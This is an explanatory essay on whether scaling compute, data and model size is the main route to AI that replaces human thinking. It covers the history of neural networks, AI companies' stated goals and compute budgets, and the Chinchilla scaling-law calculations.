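# Is scaling up current AI systems the main route to replacing human thinking?

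## What is claimed, and what scaling means

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means improving it by increasing its computation, data or size while keeping the method broadly the same. This is AI developers' most visible expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts company investment in the infrastructure for training and running AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the cost of producing one leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Several of these companies say they are building machines that can do the intellectual work people now do. Some researchers expect scaling to achieve this, while others think the systems lack abilities, such as learning from experience after training ends, that only new research can supply.

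The AI systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which means connecting them to tools such as a web browser and letting them work through a task in many steps.

### How developers build and run these systems

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets its strength, and training adjusts these numbers. Most leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 whose "attention" mechanism calculates which words in a passage matter most for interpreting the others. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

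Most companies do not publish the details of training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published an unusually full record in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models. The largest went through the usual training stages.

Pretraining came first and took most of the compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The K2 Team repeated this process over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A good part of this text was synthetic, meaning generated by software. The model has about 379 billion parameters but uses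 about 24 billion of them on any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network.

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active per token and D the number of tokens. For the K2 model this gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who wants to spend more compute at this stage can enlarge the network, feed it more text, or do both.

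After a shorter run on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, the K2 Team turned to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In an older form, people compare several of a model's responses and training favours the ones they prefer. The newer form replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether code runs or the answer to an equation is right. The team trained five separate versions of its model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions it could not answer. Each version acted in a practice environment, a checking program scored the result, and training strengthened whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can also be scaled up, with more tasks, more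 attempts at each, or longer attempts.

Finally, developers can add compute when a model is used. A model can generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Developers can also run many attempts at one problem, or many agents together. All of this is called test-time compute. Unlike training compute, it has to be used again for every question. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever the model works out is lost when the task ends unless surrounding software saves it as notes.

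Better methods can substitute for more compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The K2 Team trained two mid-sized models on the same data, one with a sparser design and a modified attention mechanism. Without any scaling up, that model nearly matched the other while using about one-seventh as many parameters per token. In practice, developers tend to change the method and the amount of compute together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

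### Three readings of the claim

"Scaling is the main route" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The strong version of the claim is that developers already have the method and need only enough compute and data to build a system that matches people. This would be false if even one human ability stayed out of reach no matter how much compute was used.

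The middle reading is that most of the gain comes from extra compute, but research has to make that compute usable, for instance by finding a kind of training that keeps producing gains as it is scaled up. A series of decisive advances that depended little on extra compute would be evidence against this reading.

The weak reading is that scaled systems are a necessary step towards replacing human thinking, but perhaps not the final one. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, described one version in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the online publication Transformer. The missing ability he discussed was continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill after training has ended. He said scaling need not solve that problem automatically, because a scaled system could work on it: "It might invent a way to solve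 continual learning, because it's a researcher." Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon. The weak reading would be wrong if a quite different design replaced human thinking first, without help from language models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, improvements had come increasingly from reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, and from compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. This counts against the strong reading in its plainest form, that a bigger pretrained network is enough, because people first had to devise a further kind of training. It is roughly what one would expect on the middle reading, since researchers found a method and developers then applied a lot of compute to it.

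A defender of the strong reading can reply that reinforcement learning is now part of the method, so enlarging it is scaling like any other. This is a fair claim about the future, but as an account of the past it makes the strong reading almost impossible to test, because every new method becomes one more thing to scale as soon as it succeeds. It seems better to count a method as research when someone introduces it and as scaling when developers only enlarge it.

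### What would count as replacing human thinking

The other half of the claim is just as vague. Companies often name their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions measure different things. Some argue that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks that claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a full profile of human mental abilities or on the efficiency of learning, and it could not be judged under economic definitions for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and the systems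 have improved since, so the individual results may not hold, but the definitions will probably still lead to different conclusions.

The easiest standard to apply is scoring as well as people on tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that in March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, which was near the estimated level of human experts, and that OpenAI's o1 later scored 91.8%, leaving the test little room to measure further improvement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, defining AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses the test batteries that psychologists give to people and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, so that a high score in one area cannot hide a gap in another.

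Test scores can mislead, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Exams written for people depend on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, but it relied partly on whether a ruler appeared in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

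Doing whole jobs is a harder standard. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The highest automation rate on the 240 projects rose from 2.5% when the index began to 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole occupation, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained and much of a real occupation is not, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

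People can also learn new things quickly, from little experience, and for good. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat favors the human, because a teenager arrives at the first lesson with years of practice at seeing and moving about, and a brain that evolution shaped for it. Even so, the difference in sample efficiency, the amount of experience needed to acquire a skill, is very large.

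A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. A company could replace an accountant with a system that learns nothing on the job, if its training had covered everything the job required. A system that learned like a child might be useless in an office for years. So the strong reading could be true of tests, nearly true of many jobs, and false of learning.

### Where the dispute comes from

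Machines that learn from examples are almost as old as AI. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron, a single layer of adjustable connections, on an IBM computer, and his team later built it as a machine with 400 light sensors and electric motors that turned its weights up and down. The perceptron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. After each training example the weights change by the rule

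w ← w + r(d − y)x

where d is the correct answer, y the machine's answer and r the size of the step. A correct answer changes nothing. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the device to lead to a computer able to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious.

A neural network with a single layer cannot learn some very simple rules, such as "answer yes if exactly one of these two inputs is on". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits like this in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and funding for neural networks fell. Both men knew that several layers could overcome this limit. Even at this early stage, making neural networks useful took both greater size, in the form of more layers, and a new algorithm for training them.

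Meanwhile, most of the field wrote knowledge into programs by hand. Transformer recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program therefore left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods able to exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He reasoned that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve, but the price of computation keeps falling and soon makes that knowledge unnecessary. In chess, programs based on human understanding lost out to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Search and learning through self-play succeeded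 in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, Sutton argued, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled and the knowledge even got in the way, until search and learning at scale brought a breakthrough.

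This argument fits the middle reading better than the strong one, which it is often taken to support. Self-play and the statistical speech models were inventions, distinguished by an advantage that grew with compute. The middle reading predicts scale-dependent methods like these. Sutton also wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which is an odd description of a system trained on the written record of human discoveries. He later became a critic of language models.

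The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-recognition networks of the time worked because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the frame. People also chose the architecture, assembled and labelled the training data, and designed the chips. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks attributed the mistake to the network's inability to judge true colour, and thought that collecting enough images to fix it would be just another way of building the knowledge in. He added that learning from billions of examples, when a person needs only a handful, suggested that something was missing.

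Brooks's argument has partly held up. He called the rising cost unsustainable, but funding continued, and transformers later did well on images without the built-in design feature he had singled out. But he also argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, and the K2 Team's choices about data, tasks and network design, which fill a long technical document, are an example of this. He and Sutton were partly answering different questions, since Sutton asked which kind of human effort works best in the long run and Brooks asked how much human effort remains.

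In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. It could pick up tasks such as translation, arithmetic and unscrambling anagrams from a few examples in its input, with no extra training. The essayist Gwern Branwen responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known statement of the idea. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written down a similar hypothesis about compute in 2017.

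Branwen's argument is based on prediction error, measured in bits per character of text. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned only how common each letter is gets down to about 5, and one that can spell reaches 3 or 4. At around 2, its sentences begin to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. Branwen argued that the remaining gap comes from everything the model still gets wrong about the world, such as whether ice cream stays frozen in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. The model would have to learn these things to close the gap, so better prediction must eventually bring understanding. Branwen also listed reasons for doubt. The necessary text might not exist, the model might keep absorbing surface detail without learning the reasoning behind it, or abstraction might need a different architecture. The argument concerns what a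 near-perfect predictor would have to know, and doesn't establish whether training can produce one at a feasible cost.

Branwen also distinguished strong and weak hypotheses, but drew the line elsewhere. His strong version matches the strong reading. His weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, holds that researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one and then scale each. This is closer to the middle reading. In the essay, he also asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards a model 100 times the size, trained on video and images as well as text, at the core of an agent practising thousands of tasks, such as coding, by reinforcement learning. The answer, in a note added in October 2025, was "Roughly, yes." Much of that forecast was about size, but the part about an agent practising tasks depended on methods GPT-3 did not have.

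## Company documents on what developers are building and how

Charters, essays, interviews and share prospectuses are the most direct evidence of what AI developers are trying to build and which version of the scaling claim they believe. They are much weaker evidence of whether the developers' plans will work. Companies also rarely address a single audience, since the same statements have to attract investors, engineers and customers.

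Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the prospectus for its share offering in October 2026. In it, the company defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and uses the term 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also tells investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve this purpose. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they tend to be more careful in a prospectus than in a speech. But even Anthropic's warnings about danger could be sincere or advertising. Critics have long called them "doom marketing", as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Statements that go against a company's interest, such as an admission that its product lacks some ability,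 therefore deserve more weight than promises, and its spending deserves more weight than either.

### The goal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on output, and "most" leaves room for some jobs to remain human. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Leaked internal documents defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. A fairly modest system could meet the profit definition if it sold well.

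The definition also affects how near the goal seems. R&D World reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, but he meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, while still being much better at some tasks than at others. That excludes physical work. His percentage is an impression, since he gave no scale for measuring it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but his example was an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

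Other executives had already begun to back away from the term. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it not very useful, and Amodei has said he always disliked it. Gizmodo took this as a quiet retreat from a goal that language models cannot reach. But the goals that replaced it are hardly less ambitious.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced this target in an October 2025 livestream, along with an interim target of a "research intern" by September 2026, according to The Information. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the interim target. By an intern it meant a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. According to Fortune (2026), the full researcher could also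 set its own research questions. Automating one profession is a narrower target than AGI, but this profession involves deciding which questions are worth asking, which is among the least routine kinds of thinking people do. OpenAI wants the system partly to help build better AI systems.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It would use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification as a good employee would. It would have no body, though it could control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses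 in a datacenter". This standard is well above matching an educated adult, and it covers almost everything people do by thinking.

DeepMind, now part of Google, long described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, openly aims to fully automate all work. It makes practice environments in which other developers' models can learn jobs by reinforcement learning.

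Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies want computers to do the "thinky thing" that lets people build moon rockets and develop new science, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called this "automating automation" and said it would make all cognitive labour economically redundant. OpenAI and Anthropic have described a similar goal in their own writing, but the redundancy is Bourgon's inference. It doesn't follow from the systems' ability alone, because whether employers keep paying people also depends on what the systems cost, what the law allows and what customers want from a human being.

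In *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means*, Kevin Scott (2022), Microsoft's chief technology officer, described the goal differently, presenting AI systems as tools that people develop to help other people with their cognitive work. He compared them to forklifts, which engineers assemble from motors, pistons and bearings to do physical work. In this comparison, a large neural network is one component of an AI system, and software engineers combine it with others. One of his examples was a program from the California Institute of Technology that solved the equations of fluid flow up to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods in some circumstances, leaving scientists to decide what to calculate. Another was an early coding assistant that wrote code from descriptions in plain English.

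Scott believed firmly in scale. He argued that larger models do better on a given task, are useful for more kinds of task, and would have to grow further for what they learned in one area to carry over to others. So a company can bet on scale without wanting to replace anyone. He also pointed out that nobody has a definition of cognitive work as exact as the physicist's definition of work, a weight lifted through a height. Without one, it is hard to say how much cognitive work a machine has taken over.

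OpenAI's recent public language is closer to Scott's than its charter was. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that the technology would give people "more capability and agency", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that he emphasized the present more and a future AGI less. The Decoder observed that the principles also served to justify some of the company's unusual business moves. OpenAI kept its target of an automated researcher, so the new language may reflect how it wants the public to see its goal more than any change in the goal itself.

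Companies also insist that people should stay in charge. OpenAI says powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", and it intends its planned AI researcher to work under human supervision. Anthropic has described three possible futures for AI's role in building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in the future Anthropic considers most likely, AI speeds up software engineering while people keep control of model research.

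Human control is compatible with the aim of automating thinking, just as the owner of a firm can be in charge of the accounts without doing any of them. It still leaves people to decide what to pursue and when to stop, but they may come under pressure to give up some of that too. In February 2026, Altman asked an audience of student programmers what would happen if an AI made better decisions than a human president or chief executive. If it were much better, he said, people would feel they had either to "tolerate worse" or to give it more influence, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

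### Amodei's seven factors

The fullest statement of the scaling route by the head of a leading developer is "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document Amodei wrote in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. It was not specifically about language models, and at the time researchers were also pursuing robotics, game-playing and reasoning as separate problems. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held the hypothesis, and recalled seven such things that matter.

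| Factor | What it covers | Quantity or method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | How much calculation the developer can use | Quantity |
| Amount of data | How many examples the model learns from | Quantity |
| Quality and breadth of data | Whether the examples cover a wide range of material | Mostly method |
| Length of training | How long the run continues | Quantity |
| An objective that scales | A goal, such as predicting text or earning a reward, that keeps improving the model as training grows | Method |
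| Normalisation and conditioning (two factors) | Techniques that keep the calculation numerically stable | Method |

Three of the seven are quantities, and they overlap, because the compute in a training run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. Someone has to design or choose the other four.

Amodei's account of GPT-1 and GPT-2 shows how much the choice of training data can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on roughly a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little for other kinds of text. For GPT-2, the company collected web pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit, which covered far more subjects. He said the model began to generalise only after this change. For instance, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a rough estimate of its own, although nobody had trained it to do this. GPT-2 was also larger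 and had more data, but Amodei credited the data's breadth.

The techniques for stability address a problem that gets worse with size. Each layer of a network passes its numbers on to the next. If each of 100 layers made them 10% larger, they would end up almost 14,000 times too big, and if each made them 10% smaller, they would shrink to less than 0.003% of their original size. Training breaks down in either case. Normalisation rescales the numbers along the way. Developers could not make use of a much larger network without something like it, although it contains no knowledge about language or the world.

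The scalable objective is the factor most relevant to the three readings. Predicting the next token works as an objective because almost any text provides a question and its answer. Reinforcement learning provides another objective, and Amodei said it now improves in the same way as pretraining, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of training time. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of training adds ten points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another ten. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pretraining, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust.

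Like Sutton's argument, the hypothesis therefore fits the middle reading best, even though it dismisses cleverness. Amodei could fairly reply that his list is short and has hardly changed since 2017, while countless ingenious techniques have come and gone. That is a substantive claim, and it has held up fairly well. But "an objective that can scale" describes a requirement, and researchers still had to find objectives that met it. As with the strong reading, almost any later invention can also be made to fit the hypothesis.

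Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to outside shocks, such as a war that destroys chip factories in Taiwan, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He thought, however, that models were already carrying over skills from tasks that can be checked. He called it a puzzle that models need trillions of words where people need far fewer, but guessed that this would not matter, and he took a similar view of learning on the job. His definition of powerful AI is less committed to the present design than these odds suggest, since it allows for a different architecture or kind of training.

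In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also wrote that AI was already speeding up the building of its successors at Anthropic and might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, was more guarded. It said the trend points to AI designing its own successor "given enough compute", but that this had not happened yet and might never happen. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that getting AI to design its own successors is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

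Anthropic's plan to automate research is odd for a company that thinks new methods hardly matter, since automating research is valuable only if the research is. The two are consistent if most of the work is engineering, meaning writing code, fixing faults and running tests so that a familiar method works at a larger size. The plan supports the middle reading if Anthropic mainly wants to automate this engineering, and the weak reading if it is counting on AI to supply ideas that its own researchers lack.

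### Insiders who expect new ideas

Sam Altman has argued for scaling as forcefully as anyone. At the student event TreeHacks in February, he said OpenAI began with "one idea", that making neural networks bigger seemed to matter, and pushed on it to see what would happen. GPT-2 convinced him that the idea was right, and he said the results felt like discovering a new law of physics.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quoted Altman as willing to bet that "there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as the transformer had been over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processed text one word at a time. Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's statement 14 months earlier that OpenAI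 knew how to build AGI.

Altman's remark probably comes from the TreeHacks talk, although The Stanford Daily's account does not include it. According to a reader who commented on Marcus's article, someone had asked Altman which neglected field today resembled OpenAI in 2016. He named new architectures, and added that models were finally smart enough to help find one. If so, he was advising ambitious students where to look for a large gain, not conceding that AGI is impossible without it. Marcus's headline goes beyond the words he quotes. Still, someone who believed the present design needed only more compute would have little reason to expect another advance as large as the transformer. Altman's claim that AI can help find it is close to the weak reading.

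In a later talk at Stanford, Altman still backed scaling, saying that betting against the scaling of language models seemed "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He noted that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that able people had long failed to resolve. He also said that language models seemed much worse than people at very long tasks requiring a lot of judgment. That remark is probably more informative than his defence of scaling, because a chief executive has no commercial reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

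Leading researchers at Google DeepMind are more explicit that something may be missing. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, has put the chance that one or two big ideas are still needed at about 50%. Yet at Google's developer conference in 2026 he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and thought AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. The two views are consistent if he expects researchers to find the missing ideas quickly, so a short forecast doesn't by itself imply a belief that scaling is enough.

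In an article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, praises current models for coding, mathematics and increasingly general reasoning, and says he would probably have called them AGI had he seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. This criticism is more credible than a rival's would be because it concerns his own product. He still has some self-interest in making it, since a laboratory that wants to hire inventive researchers has a reason to tell them there is more to invent.

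Brockman said that about two years of research were coming to fruition in Spud, a new OpenAI pretraining run. He added that a better pretrained model helps at every later stage because it makes fewer mistakes when it begins learning by trial and error. An outsider would see one big run and call the result scaling, but the people who built it were testing many separate improvements in that run.

### Where the compute goes

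Three AI companies spent only a minority of their research and development compute budgets on the long final runs that produce new models, according to estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of models it released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million on final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. If developers thought that size was nearly everything, one might expect final runs to take most of the spending.

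Epoch AI, the research organisation that published both analyses, derived the OpenAI figure from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. To estimate the cost of the final run of GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each, all values within Epoch's ranges, would cost about $350 million.

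For most other models the researchers started from an estimate of training compute and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the type of chip that Denain and Wu assumed, this would cost about $4.5 million if each chip ran at a quarter of its peak speed and cost $2 an hour. That is far less than the leading companies' budgets, and it excludes what the K2 Team spent on working out what to train.

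These estimates are rough. OpenAI's documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter of that year. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The percentages are also shares of spending. The final run's share of actual calculation is probably higher, because chips stand idle more often during experiments. Three companies are also too few to establish a general pattern. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on exploration because they can copy what has worked for the leaders, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai.

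Even with generous allowances for error, the final training run was a minor part of OpenAI's development spending in 2024. The other nine-tenths did not all go to new ideas. Generating synthetic data is closer to producing raw material, and many experiments test how a known method behaves at larger scale. But the figures are evidence against the view that OpenAI already has the methods it needs and only has to scale them up, because a company in that position would have little use for so many experiments.

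They also show that research at these companies uses a great deal of compute. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025 on computing capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Using earlier press reports, Epoch AI estimated that about $4.1 billion of the company's compute spending that year went to research and development and $2.7 billion to running models for users. In its account of automated research, OpenAI called compute a limiting factor on progress that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks. Researchers need large trials because a method that works in a small trial can fail in a large one. This makes the distinction between scale and research less clear, because a company that buys more chips can also test more ideas.

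However, the two compete when the stock of chips is fixed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT, but it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume. Part of the difficulty, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's estimated 500,000 chips for three months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute was already serving users, so such a run would have left almost nothing for experiments.

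## Scaling experiments and what more compute buys

A mistake in a training run that uses half of a company's chips for three months is expensive, so developers first train a family of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to predict how the large model will perform. If the large model performs close to the prediction, they have some reason to trust the curve for the next increase in scale. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, but it only summarizes measurements on one kind of model and one kind of task, and a change of method can produce a different curve.

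Researchers have published such curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. More compute helps in each case, but at very different prices.

### Pretraining

Most pretraining experiments measure the loss, a model's average error in predicting text. The error for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero.

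In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows, so each doubling of size cuts the loss by about the same percentage. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than the earlier GPT-3, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

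This turned out to be a poor way to spend the money. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and divided each in many ways, from a small network trained on a lot of text to a large one trained on little. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller networks could not absorb the text and larger ones had not seen enough of it. As the budget rose, the best network size and amount of text grew in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

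Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the model further. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so short training runs looked worse than they were. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reran the comparison and found that the schedule made little difference to the best split between model size and training text. Other details mattered more, including a warm-up phase that was too long for the smallest models and settings that had not been tuned separately for each size. After correcting them, the researchers got nearly the same answer as Hoffmann's team. So flaws in the setup of small runs can make a scaling curve misleading even when it is smooth over many orders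 of magnitude.

The DeepMind team then tested its prediction using the compute that had gone into Gopher, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. It predicted that the best model for that compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and needed less compute to run because it was four times smaller. The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and because it compared only two large runs. But the main result has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes did not meaningfully change it.

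Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because language is never fully predictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "she ordered a". A / N^α is the penalty for the network's limited size, and B / D^β is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

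For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table covers this tenfold increase and two more.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
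|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.072, or less than 4%. This raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%, and even an ideal predictor would reach only 18.5%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.051, and the one after that by 0.036. A hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove.

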